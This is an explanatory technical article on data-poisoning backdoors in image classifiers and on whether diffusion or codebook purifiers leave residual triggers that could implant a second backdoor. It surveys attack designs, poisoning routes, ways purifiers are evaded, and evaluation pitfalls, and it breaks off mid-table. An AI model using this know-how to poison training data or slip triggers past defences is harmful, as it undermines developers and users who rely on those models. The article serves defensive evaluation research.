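# Residual triggers in purified training data, and whether they can implant a second backdoor

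## Backdoors, dataset purification and leftover triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. When an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose. On all other inputs, it behaves normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add samples that pair the trigger with the chosen output, and the model learns this association during ordinary training. A developer who gathers data from outside sources can try to clean it first. One kind of cleaning, purification, keeps the suspicious samples but rewrites them, usually with a generative model, to remove the trigger while preserving the useful content.

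Purifying images by rewriting them may still leave a faint trace of the trigger. A model trained on these images might learn that trace as a new trigger, and an attacker who knows the purifier could plan for this in advance.

An attacker doesn't need much access to poison a dataset. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection links to.

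### A white patch on 5,000 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, with 50,000 training images split evenly among ten classes such as airplane, bird and frog. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 training images from the nine classes other than airplane, pastes a white 3-by-3-pixel square into the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The target label is "airplane", and the poison rate, which is the share of training images altered, is 10%. *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its purifier with a nearly identical example, in which a poisoned model calls a bird an airplane because of a mark in the lower right corner.

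Half of the 10,000 images now labeled "airplane" show no airplane and have only the white square in common. Although the square covers just nine of an image's 1,024 pixels, a network trained on this set learns to assign the label when it detects either wings and a fuselage or the square in the corner. T(x) denotes an image x with the trigger applied, where T is the trigger function. Here T pastes a patch, but in other attacks it warps the image slightly or blends a faint pattern over all of it.

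The backdoor barely reduces ordinary performance. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, put a 2-by-2 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting classifier labeled 88.41% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.48% for one without the backdoor. It assigned the target label to 100% of triggered images.

That 100% is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. The test images should come from other classes, as in the definition in *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), because an airplane with a white corner is still an airplane. If airplanes stay in, they make up a tenth of the test set, and a clean model scores about 10%. But the formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test set. *Salient Conditional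 Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (May, Tatro and colleagues, 2023) tests defences against a patch attack on several networks. For one of them, ResNet-50, counting only the model's top answer, it reports an ASR of 11% or 12% for four of five defences on CIFAR-10 and 1% for all four defences on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. These figures look a lot like what a clean model would score with the target class left in, which is about 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred.

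The attack in the example is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the label, so a picture of a bird is labelled "airplane". In clean-label poisoning every label stays correct, and the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. A 10% poison rate would mean altering all 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10, and clean-label experiments more often poison about 1%. A bare patch also works poorly in this setting, because the network can learn the label from the airplane itself and has little need of the patch. Attackers therefore perturb or resynthesise the images as well, so that the trigger becomes the easier cue. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that perturb an image and leave its label alone.

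### Filtering, relabelling and purification

Sanitisation is any cleaning of a dataset before training. Its simplest form is filtering, which removes suspected samples. Han and colleagues compare each training image with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. Against attacks that use no trigger, their filter found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and discarded under 2% of the data. Against backdoors, it was the only defence they tried that suppressed the attack without discarding too much data. Filtering leaves no weakened triggers behind, because it either removes a sample entirely or leaves it unchanged, with any trigger at full strength.

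Authors use the word "purification" loosely. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calls its method dataset purification, but the method detects and removes poisoned samples, which is filtering.

Relabelling keeps the image, including the trigger, and corrects the label, so the bird with the white corner is labelled "bird" again. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, for models that take an image and a prompt and write text by filling in masked words. They train the model on the poisoned data, then hide the parts of each image that most influence its answer, record the answer it gives without them, and fine-tune it on the original image paired with the new answer. ASR fell from over 90% to typically under 5%. Keeping the triggered images with corrected answers also removed the backdoor better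 than retraining on the clean samples alone, presumably because the model is then trained on examples where the trigger doesn't change the answer.

Purification changes the image and may or may not include relabelling, which makes a large difference for leftover triggers. If a purified image of a bird keeps the label "airplane", any trace of the patch remains a clue to that label. If the image gets its true label back, the traces are spread over nine classes and predict very little. Relabelling doesn't help with clean-label poison, because the labels are already correct and all the traces are on images of airplanes.

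### How a purifier rewrites an image

Many image purifiers use a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. May and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to turn one against backdoors. Purification uses only part of the model's range. It first adds Gaussian noise to the image x₀ for t steps, which comes down to one formula:

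xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is freshly drawn random noise, with one value for each pixel and colour, and ᾱₜ is a number that starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so the image fades as the noise increases. The network then removes the noise step by step until the picture looks clean. Because it learned from ordinary photographs, it can rebuild feathers and sky from what is left of them, but it has not learned to draw white squares in corners.

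Too few steps leave the patch in place, but too many replace the bird with a different one. Out of a standard 1,000 steps, Zhou and colleagues use 150, and Bhat and colleagues use 75 when they train a classifier from scratch. Even 150 steps do not hide the patch. Under the usual linear noise schedule, ᾱₜ is then about 0.79, so the image keeps 89% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.46 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A white pixel on a mid-grey background still stands out by nearly twice that standard deviation, and the patch has nine such pixels side by side. Much of the removal therefore depends on the denoiser. Zhou and colleagues repeat the cycle five times.

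Bhat and colleagues also built an energy-based purifier. A network gives each image an energy score, which is low for natural-looking images and tends to be higher for poisoned ones. The purifier then changes the pixels in many small steps to lower the energy, adding some random noise at each step.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) uses a vector-quantised purifier instead. An encoder reduces the image to an 8-by-8 grid of vectors, the purifier replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 stored ones (the codebook), and a decoder rebuilds the image from the replacements. This takes a single pass and runs over 50 times faster than the iterative methods. *PUREVQ-GAN* describes the codebook as a bottleneck that attackers "cannot bypass", but this goes beyond the evidence, which covers only three existing attacks, none of which takes the purifier into account. The grid can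 hold 576 bits (64 positions with 512 options each), and a trigger needs to get only one bit through.

### The residual trigger

If P is the purifier and T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, the residual trigger is the difference between P(T(x)) and P(x). Comparing P(T(x)) with the original x would be a mistake, because the difference would include the softened edges and shifted colours that purification produces in every image, with or without a trigger.

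With diffusion and energy-based purifiers, P is random. Two runs on the same bird image give slightly different outputs, so a single pair of outputs proves little. The comparison has to cover many noise draws for T(x) and many for x, and test whether the two sets of outputs differ in their averages or in any other way a classifier could detect. The vector-quantised purifier is simpler to test because a single pass involves no noise, so the patch leaves a trace only if it changes at least one of the 64 grid entries.

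Bhat and colleagues found that purified clean images and purified poisoned images end up at similar distances from the clean original. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the trace is gone, since two images can be equally far from a third and still differ from each other. Even a faint trace may be harmful, because the clean-label attacks that Branch and colleagues study work while typically changing no pixel value by more than 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

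### What a model can learn from purified data

A fresh model trained on the purified dataset may have no backdoor, the original backdoor, or a second backdoor. The original backdoor has survived if the attacker's unpurified trigger still activates it. For example, the attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) kept an attack success rate above 50% on three datasets after DataElixir had purified the data. The model learns a second backdoor from residual triggers, which can then activate it. Zhou and colleagues tested for this second backdoor directly and call it a "residual backdoor".

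A surviving original backdoor and a second backdoor need different tests. To look for the original, the tester shows the model T(x), a bird with a crisp white square. This test can miss a second backdoor because the model has seen mostly purified traces of the patch. It may now associate "airplane" with a slight smudge in the corner or a change of texture too faint for anyone to notice, and a crisp square might not activate that association. The right test image for a second backdoor is P(T(x)), which an attacker can produce by running the same purifier. A low ASR on P(T(x)) does not rule out a surviving original backdoor, because the purifier may have removed the feature that the model responds to.

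| Model trained on | Test images | What a high ASR indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | T(x) | The original attack works |
| Poisoned data | P(T(x)) | Purifying inputs at inference does not stop it |
| Purified data | T(x) | The original backdoor survived |
| Purified data | P(T(x)) | Possibly a second backdoor |

A high ASR on P(T(x)) doesn't by itself establish a second backdoor, because a surviving original backdoor might also respond to a weak copy of its own trigger. It would be much better evidence if the ASR on T(x) were low.

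In some systems, the attacker does not need to run the purifier. Branch and colleagues purify test images as well as training images, so the attacker only has to submit T(x), and the defender's purifier turns it into P(T(x)) before it reaches the model. Bhat and colleagues purify only the training data, so an attacker who wants to use a residual trigger has to supply it at inference.

### Other places to put a defence

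Purifying a dataset before training often uses the same tools as cleaning inputs at inference, so the two are easy to confuse. An inference-time purifier cleans each image before an already trained, possibly backdoored model processes it. This leaves any backdoor in place and aims to keep the trigger from reaching the model. Nobody trains on the cleaned images, so they cannot implant a second backdoor. In model repair, the defender changes a backdoored model's weights, for example by pruning neurons or fine-tuning. *TimeGuard* (2026) also lists in-training defences, which alter the training procedure so that poisoned samples have less influence.

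Several of the newest purifiers work only on inputs. Yu and colleagues blur the image and then restore it with a text-to-image model, guided by tags such as "church" and "clock" that a separate network assigns to the picture. *ODPure* (2026) protects object detectors without access to the training data or the model's internals. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), finds and removes trigger regions under the same restrictions. Yu and colleagues also compare their method with DataElixir, but they apply DataElixir only to test images. Their figures for it therefore measure how a poisoned model performs on purified images, not what a model would learn from training on them.

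There are fewer methods for purifying training data. DataElixir, PureGen and PureVQ-GAN purify images, and the method of Wan and colleagues rewrites the answers in image-and-text data. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training, 33% act during it, and less than 5% act before it or are hybrids. They also found that researchers almost never test a defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. An attacker looking for a residual trigger would be adaptive in this sense.

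## What theory says about erasing a trigger

Purification may not destroy a trigger. At the usual settings, the noise that a diffusion purifier adds leaves most triggers easy to detect for anyone who knows what to look for. The denoiser has to do the rest of the erasing, and the available theorems guarantee much less about denoisers than about noise.

### What the noise leaves behind

A trigger changes a clean image x into x + d, where d lists the change to each pixel value. The purifier scales both images by √a and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 − a to every pixel value, where a stands for ᾱₜ, the share of the image's variance that remains after t steps. The noised clean image therefore follows a Gaussian distribution centred on √a·x, and the noised triggered image follows one with the same variance centred on √a·(x + d).

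The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average evidence that one sample gives about which distribution it came from, and each unit, or nat, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, a formula that *CLIPure* (2025) also uses to analyse purification. Here the centres lie √a·d apart, so

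KL = a·‖d‖² / (2(1 − a))

where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared changes.

Later processing cannot raise this figure. *LoRID* (2024) proves this for a single noising step by treating the image before and after the step as a pair. Because the step applies the same rule to clean and triggered images, the divergence of the pair equals the divergence before the step. It also equals the divergence after the step plus a remainder that cannot be negative, so the divergence cannot increase. The argument works for any rule that does not depend on where the image came from, including denoising and further cycles of noise. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the divergence that remains after later processing.

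Under the standard linear schedule, the noise variance added per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so a is 0.788 after DataElixir's 150 steps. This is consistent with *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), which reports a total noise variance of 0.012 after 30 steps and 0.606 after 300 for the same schedule. On a scale from −1 to 1, a white 3-by-3 patch on a mid-grey background shifts 27 values by 1, so ‖d‖² is 27 and the divergence is about 50 nats. A faint pattern that shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 of the full range has a ‖d‖² of 12.1 and a divergence of about 22.5 nats.

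| Noising steps | Contrast kept | White patch (nats) | 8/255 everywhere (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 97% | 208 | 93 |
| 150 | 89% | 50 | 22.5 |
| 300 | 63% | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| 570 | 19% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An observer who has both versions of the bird picture and must guess which one the purifier noised would guess wrong less than once in three million tries at 50 nats, and about once in 2,500 at 22.5 nats. Raising the error rate for the patch to 31% takes around 570 steps, and by then little of the bird is left.

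A classifier has less information than this observer because it never sees the original picture. At the settings people use, the bounds are too high for noise alone to guarantee that the trigger is erased. But a high upper bound doesn't prove that any of the trigger survives, because a denoiser that returned the same photograph for every input would still bring the divergence to zero.

### What the denoiser has to do

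The best-known theorems on diffusion purification come from work on purifying inputs at inference. Nie, Guo and colleagues proved in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) that the divergence between clean and attacked images falls steadily as the noise grows. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) shows that it also falls with each further round of purification. Neither theorem gives a useful rate, so the divergence can still be large when purification stops.

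A second theorem by Nie and colleagues gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the full size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is never smaller than the trigger itself. The theorem describes the harm done by too much noise but does not guarantee that purification removes the trigger. *ADBM* (2024) proves a stronger result for its own purifier, showing that the expected distance between the purified and clean images shrinks as the training loss falls. It also notes that no equally strong guarantee follows for the method of Nie and colleagues.

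The divergence does indicate how hard it is for the denoiser to remove a trigger. Suppose an ideal denoiser chooses among all possible original pictures by weighing how plausible each one is as a photograph and how well it fits the noisy pixels. For the patched bird, the noisy pixels favour "white square" over "no white square" by 50 nats on average, or odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. The denoiser will usually remove the square only if its training photographs make the square implausible by an even larger factor. For the 8/255 pattern, the odds are about 6 billion to 1. A pattern that breaks the usual relations between neighbouring pixels can be that implausible, because each of the picture's thousands of values adds to the implausibility.

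A trigger that resembles something in ordinary photographs, such as a reflection in a window or slightly warmer light, incurs almost no such penalty. An ideal denoiser would keep it for the same reason it keeps the bird. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* describes a similar approach, in which the attack alters an image's compressed representation partway through a diffusion model's denoising, and the remaining steps turn the alteration into ordinary-looking detail.

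Research on invisible watermarks has reached a similar result, although there the attacker is the one who purifies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that adding noise to a marked image and regenerating it can defeat every possible detector, whichever denoiser is used, as long as the watermark's total pixel change is limited. The noise must be large compared with the mark, however, and 150 steps do not add enough to meet that condition for a white patch. The proof does not cover watermarks that alter the content of the picture, and one such scheme, Tree-Ring, resisted the attack in their experiments.

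Unnatural changes can also survive purification if the attacker calculates how they will pass through the noising and denoising. Lee and Kim did this against the purifier of Nie and colleagues, with changes of at most 8/255. The classifier's accuracy on the purified images fell to 47%, compared with 74% under the attack method that Nie and colleagues had used. For another diffusion purifier, accuracy fell from 76% to 24%. These attacks tailor each change to a single image and an already trained classifier. Preserving a trigger is harder because the same trace has to survive on hundreds of images.

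### Getting one bit through a codebook

A vector-quantised purifier adds no noise, so the capacity of its code limits how much information survives. PureVQ-GAN's code can hold 576 bits, and recording that a trigger is present takes only one.

Branch and colleagues give two arguments that attackers cannot bypass this bottleneck, but neither is conclusive. The first is that a perturbation cannot precisely control which stored vectors the purifier selects. However, the attacker doesn't need precise control, only some code that appears more often in triggered images than in others. The second is that the code has room for a natural image but not for an image and a poison signal together. But the signal doesn't need extra room, because it can displace part of the image. Each of the 64 grid entries corresponds to a 4-by-4 pixel block, so a 3-by-3 patch in the corner can take over a single entry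 and leave the other 63 to describe the bird.

Their measure of image quality also suggests that purification leaves a residual trigger. They report that purified images match their inputs to better than 40 decibels on average, which means a typical error of at most 2.55 steps out of 255. If that held for a clean image and for the same image with an 8-step change at every pixel, the two purified versions would still differ by at least 8 − 2 × 2.55 = 2.9 steps, and that difference would be a residual trigger. However, purification may reconstruct the few poisoned images less accurately than the average. The reported average is also surprisingly high for a code that uses 576 bits to represent 3,072 colour values.

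More direct tests of the claim about control show that an attacker can have a good deal of control over the codes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked image tokenisers, which encode pictures with a codebook in the same way. Their small perturbations changed about 125 of 128 codes, even when the attack failed to change the final answer. They also got a captioning model to describe a second image by moving the first image's internal representation towards that of the second.

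In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) encoded medical scans, decoded them and passed the resulting images to a classifier, the same order of operations as in PureVQ-GAN. Tiny perturbations survived encoding and decoding, and for all four tokenisers they reduced the classifier's AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from between 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.013 or less. A different attack changed nearly all the codes but barely affected the classifier, so the number of changed codes is a poor measure of how much of a perturbation survives.

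Both studies examine models that are already trained and perturbations fitted to each image, and neither covers PureVQ-GAN. They weaken the stated reason for considering PureVQ-GAN secure, but they don't show that a fixed trigger would survive its purification and implant a backdoor.

### When a model learns the trace

A surviving trace does no harm unless a model learns to predict a label from it. For that to happen, the trace must look similar across samples, the samples that carry it must share a label, and it must be easy to learn compared with the features that really distinguish the classes. If the purifier turns the patch into a bright smudge on one image and a change of texture on another, the model has no single pattern to learn.

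Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, put similar conditions into a theorem. It limits the attack's failure rate, the share of fresh triggered images that the model does not assign to the target label. In the form that *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* gives, with some letters changed, it reads:

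failure rate ≤ λ · O( (L + C)/α + √(ln(1/δ)/(Nα)) + ε + τ + (λ − 1)/λ )

The O(…) hides constant factors, so the bound shows what helps an attack but cannot predict an actual ASR. Its terms are as follows.

- L is the model's average loss on the poisoned training set. The model must fit the poisoned samples well, and merely classifying them correctly is not enough.
- C measures how flexible the family of networks is. In most cases it approaches zero as the number of training samples N grows.
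- α is the share of target-class samples that carry the trigger. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 with clean labels means altering 10% of one class, so α is 0.1 and the bound multiplies L and C by ten.
- The square root allows for an unlucky draw of training data. The bound holds with a probability of at least about 1 − δ.
- ε is the confidence with which a model trained on clean data still recognises target-class images after the attacker adds the trigger. It is small when the trigger hides what makes an airplane look like an airplane.
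- τ compares the poisoned model's response to the trigger alone with its response to the trigger on an image, after subtracting what a clean model would do in each case. It is small when the trigger is a shortcut, a pattern so simple that a straight-line rule can separate the samples that have it from those that don't.
- λ compares how often each form of the trigger appears on other classes and on the target class. It equals 1 if the trigger is identical on every image.

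Yu, Liu and colleagues checked the conditions on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 1% of the images with different kinds of trigger. In the table, a high loss for the clean model means the trigger hides the true features well, and a low shortcut loss means the trigger is easy to learn. An ASR of 10% means the attack has no effect, because their test set includes the target class.

| Trigger | Largest change | Clean model's loss | Shortcut loss | ASR |
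|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random pattern on every image | 16/255 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Same optimised pattern on every image | 16/255 | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
| Noise that hides each image's true features | 16/255 | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Shortcut noise | 16/255 | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Mixture of feature-hiding and shortcut noise | 16/255 | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |
| Same random pattern on every image | 32/255 | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |

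Doubling the strength of the random pattern raised the ASR from 12% to 99%. A purifier may therefore only need to weaken a trigger below some threshold, rather than erase it completely. But an attacker who knows the purifier can start with a stronger trigger or design one to survive purification. Yu, Liu and colleagues found that one defence, a filter that removes fine detail from images, cut the ASR of their attack to 28%. When they designed the attack to account for the filter, the ASR was 62%.

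Nobody has proved the bound for residual triggers, but its terms suggest how purification affects an attack. A purifier loosens the bound by raising ε if it restores the airplane's own features, or by raising λ if it leaves a different trace on each image. An attack can still succeed when the bound is loose. Feature-hiding noise at 32/255 reached an ASR of about 80% even though it varied a lot between images.

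The evidence on ε is mixed as well. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, the clean model's confidence after an existing attack was 0.33 on natural images and 0.45 on images from a diffusion model. This difference may be relevant because purified images also come from a generative model. On a dataset of pet photographs, however, the corresponding figures were 0.29 and 0.30. The paper's own trigger scored 0.38 on the first dataset, worse than the existing attack's 0.33 on natural images, but it was far more successful.

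### What relabelling changes

Relabelling changes the correlation between the trace and the label. Once every label in the white-patch example is correct, the 5,000 images with the trace are split among nine classes, about 556 in each. None are labelled "airplane", so the trace becomes weak evidence against that label.

The relabelling does not have to be perfect. If it misses one image in ten, 500 images with the trace are still labelled airplane, but so many have moved that each other class also has 500, and the trace has almost no predictive value. If it misses three in ten, 1,500 images with the trace are labelled airplane and about 389 have each of the other labels, so a model can again learn to associate the trace with airplanes. DataElixir both rewrites the images and assigns new labels, so a low ASR after the full procedure does not show that the rewriting removed the trigger.

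With clean-label poison, the trigger stays tied to the target label because there are no wrong labels to correct. In the bound, α stays at 0.1 if the attacker alters 500 of the 5,000 airplanes. Purification can still weaken the attack by undoing the changes that hid the airplane, so that the network relies less on what remains of the trigger.

### Guarantees from certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, built one from diffusion purification. They add noise of strength σ to the whole training set, denoise it, train a model and record its label for a test image. They repeat this many times and take the most common label as the prediction. If a share p of the models agrees on that label, no poisoning can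 change the prediction as long as its total size across all training images stays below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

They trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models for this, at 15 seconds each. Even if all 10,000 agreed, the certified limit would be little more than 3σ, and the largest σ in their experiments was 1. A change of 8/255 across one image has a size of 3.5, the square root of the 12.1 above, so the certificate covers roughly one such image, while a typical attacker alters 500. The guarantee also applies only to the models' combined vote, not to a single model trained once on purified data.

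The certificate does not hold for backdoors, as Hong and colleagues point out, because the attacker also changes the test image by adding the trigger. Their experiments with one clean-label backdoor, Sleeper Agent, show that this gap matters in practice. Light denoising (σ = 0.1) cut the attack's success rate from 35% to 17% when they limited the change to each pixel, but raised it from 40.5% to 66.5% when they limited the total change to each image. In the second case, stronger denoising (σ = 0.25) brought the rate down to 19.5%, but the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 72%.

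*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a guarantee against combined changes to training and test data, without using a purifier. One version splits the training set into parts, trains a model on each, adds noise to the test image and takes the most common predicted label. A changed training sample can affect only the model trained on its part. With 100 parts, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the guarantee can cover at most 49 changed samples, because 50 could change half the votes. Purifying each image separately beforehand, with a purifier trained on other data, would preserve this guarantee because it would not increase the number of changed samples. It would not extend the guarantee to the 500 samples that clean-label attackers usually poison.

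## How to test for a second backdoor

To implant a second backdoor, an attacker needs poison that still works after purification and training. In symbols, the attacker looks for poisoned samples D′ and a trigger T that maximise

Pr[ M(P(T(x))) = y* ], where M = Train(P(D ∪ D′))

Here D is the clean part of the dataset, M is the model trained on the whole purified dataset, y* is the target label, and x is a random image from another class. The purifier P appears twice because it leaves traces in the training images, and the attacker then reproduces those traces in a test image. The attacker can make D′ only a small share of the dataset and has to keep M accurate on ordinary images, or the developer would notice.

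This is hard to maximise because evaluating the expression requires a whole training run. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) addresses a similar nested problem for filters. The attacker adds up to 3% poisoned data, and the defender then discards the 5% of each class that looks most anomalous. The attacker tries to maximise the trained model's error using poison that passes the filter. In one of the paper's methods, the attacker avoids retraining for every candidate by first choosing a faulty model and then searching for data that would make training produce it.

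These attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The older attacks tested were not designed to evade the filters, and none got past them. But knowing the defence does not guarantee success, as one of the new attacks barely affected a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s.

Koh and colleagues wanted to raise a model's overall error, not to implant a backdoor. A purifier also presents the attacker with a different problem from a filter, because it rewrites samples, often in random ways, and the attacker has to predict what will be left of them.

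### Attackers of increasing strength

A low ASR means little unless we know how hard the attacker tried. From weakest to strongest, an attacker could:

1. Reuse a standard trigger and purify the test inputs, as Zhou and colleagues did when they tested DataElixir.
2. Run many triggers through a copy of the purifier and keep those whose traces survive best.
3. Optimise the poison with the purifier in the loop, adjusting each sample according to what purification does to it.
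4. Do all this and also strengthen the residual pattern at inference. The traces in the training images may be faint, but the attacker controls the test image and can add the same pattern at several times its original strength.

Selecting a trigger takes little effort and can make a large difference to the result. *ODPure* tests this on a purifier that cleans the inputs of an already backdoored object detector, rather than training data. With a solid white patch as the trigger, the attack success rate was still 62.3% after purification in one setting. The paper's explanation is that a plain patch has no fine texture for the noise to break up, so the diffusion model may treat it as part of the scene.

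Strengthening the pattern also takes little work. A tester can average the difference between P(T(x)) and P(x) over many images and noise draws, then add multiples of that average to new images. This works only if the trace looks similar across images, as it must for a model to learn it.

Optimising the poison is much harder, because the attacker has to calculate how a small change to an image will affect the purifier's output. Research on attacks against already trained classifiers shows that an evaluator can easily get this calculation wrong and overrate a defence.

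### What went wrong in tests of input purifiers

An optimising attack follows gradients, which measure how the classifier's output changes with each pixel. With a diffusion purifier in front of the classifier, the gradients must pass back through many denoising steps. This takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations used shortcuts.

Lee and Kim compared several attacks on DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues. The classifier kept 81% accuracy under BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. It kept 64% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Lee and Kim's own attack cut accuracy to 47% by passing gradients directly through a shortened version of the denoising and averaging them over repeated random purifications. The accuracy of another defence, DISCO, fell from 47% under BPDA to zero.

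Poor gradients can make a harmful defence look helpful. SODEF, which is not a diffusion purifier, seemed to raise a classifier's accuracy under attack from 54% without the defence to 58% with it, but accuracy with SODEF was only 49% when the attack used direct gradients.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, included the purifier in the attacker's objective, much as in the expression above. Their attack maximises the classifier's loss on the purified image while keeping the unpurified image close to the original. It stores the intermediate images and rebuilds the calculation one step at a time, so memory use stays almost constant even with 1,000 steps. The attack cut DiffPure's accuracy from 71% to 47%, nearly the same figure that Lee and Kim had reached with a different method. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and *ADBM* also found, using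 exact gradients, that earlier tests had been too weak.

Most tests also failed to account for the randomness of purification. They purified the final attacked image once and recorded whether the classifier got it right, but *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can resubmit an image until a favourable noise draw comes up. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) purified each image ten times, and also found and fixed errors in earlier gradient code. The classifier was right all ten times for only 17% of attacked images, compared with 89% of clean ones. A majority vote over the ten versions raised accuracy under attack to 39%. DiffAttack adds a term that pushes partly denoised images away from their normal denoising path, but *DiffBreak* found little or no benefit from it once the gradients were correct.

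They then tried smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels. They limited how different the image could look, but not how much a single pixel could change. Accuracy fell to about 3%, even with a vote over 128 purifications. This result and the white patch that survived ODPure suggest that tests should include triggers without fine texture.

Repeated draws matter for a second backdoor too, because an attacker can purify the same triggered image many times and submit every version. A test should report the ASR for a single draw and the share of images for which at least one of, say, ten draws succeeds. Purified images without a trigger should get the same number of draws, because more draws also produce more accidental errors.

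### Adaptive testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now widely accept that a defence should be tested against attacks that take it into account. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's language model, argues for this because attacks that ignore a defence make it look safer than it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives an example with AI agents that read web-shop pages. When the agent's images went through JPEG compression first, its accuracy was 40% under attacks that ignored the compression and 8% under attacks that accounted for it. The test used only 60 pages, but the reported intervals (28% to 52% and 2% to 17%) do not overlap.

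An attacker may not need to know which purifier the defender uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed attacks against one diffusion purifier and applied them unchanged to eight other defences, including simple filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion purifiers. With changes of at most 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. However, all the systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it.

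Testing is less consistent in practice than these results might suggest, partly because strong attacks can take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes spending about 2,000 GPU hours training a network to imitate a diffusion purifier, but the resulting attack failed. A later attack on a weaker purifier, with nine diffusion steps, succeeded after two days on two GPUs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still uses BPDA because exact gradients take too much computation, three years after Lee and Kim showed how weak BPDA can be against image purifiers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken either of the two main diffusion purifiers for text.

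All of these attacks alter the input to an existing model. Optimising poison for a second backdoor is harder because the attacker has to account for the effects of both the purifier and a training run, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The results of the input attacks are a good reason to distrust a low ASR from a weak attacker, but they don't show how often a stronger attacker would succeed in implanting a second backdoor.

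### The comparisons a test needs

Suppose a tester adds the trigger to test images, purifies them, and finds that a model trained on purified data assigns the target label to 4% of them. The model may have a weak second backdoor, or it may be misclassifying the images because purification blurs them, and a blurred bird sometimes looks like an airplane.

To tell these apart, the tester needs a second model, trained on a clean version of the dataset that has gone through the same purifier. Each model then labels four versions of every test image from outside the target class. Each letter in the table is the share of images that the model assigns to the target label.

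| Test images | Model trained on purified poisoned data | Model trained on purified clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, x | a | e |
| Purified, P(x) | b | f |
| Triggered, T(x) | c | g |
| Triggered, then purified, P(T(x)) | d | h |

The effect of the second backdoor is

(d − b) − (h − f)

Subtracting b removes the errors that purification causes without any trigger. The difference h − f is the leftover trigger's effect on a model that never saw it in training. For example, a white smudge that looks like pale sky may push any model towards "airplane". The corresponding effect for the original backdoor is (c − a) − (g − e).

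In the following invented example, both purifiers leave an ASR of 4% on triggered-then-purified images. All figures are percentages.

| Test images | Blurry purifier, poisoned data | Blurry purifier, clean data | Sharp purifier, poisoned data | Sharp purifier, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
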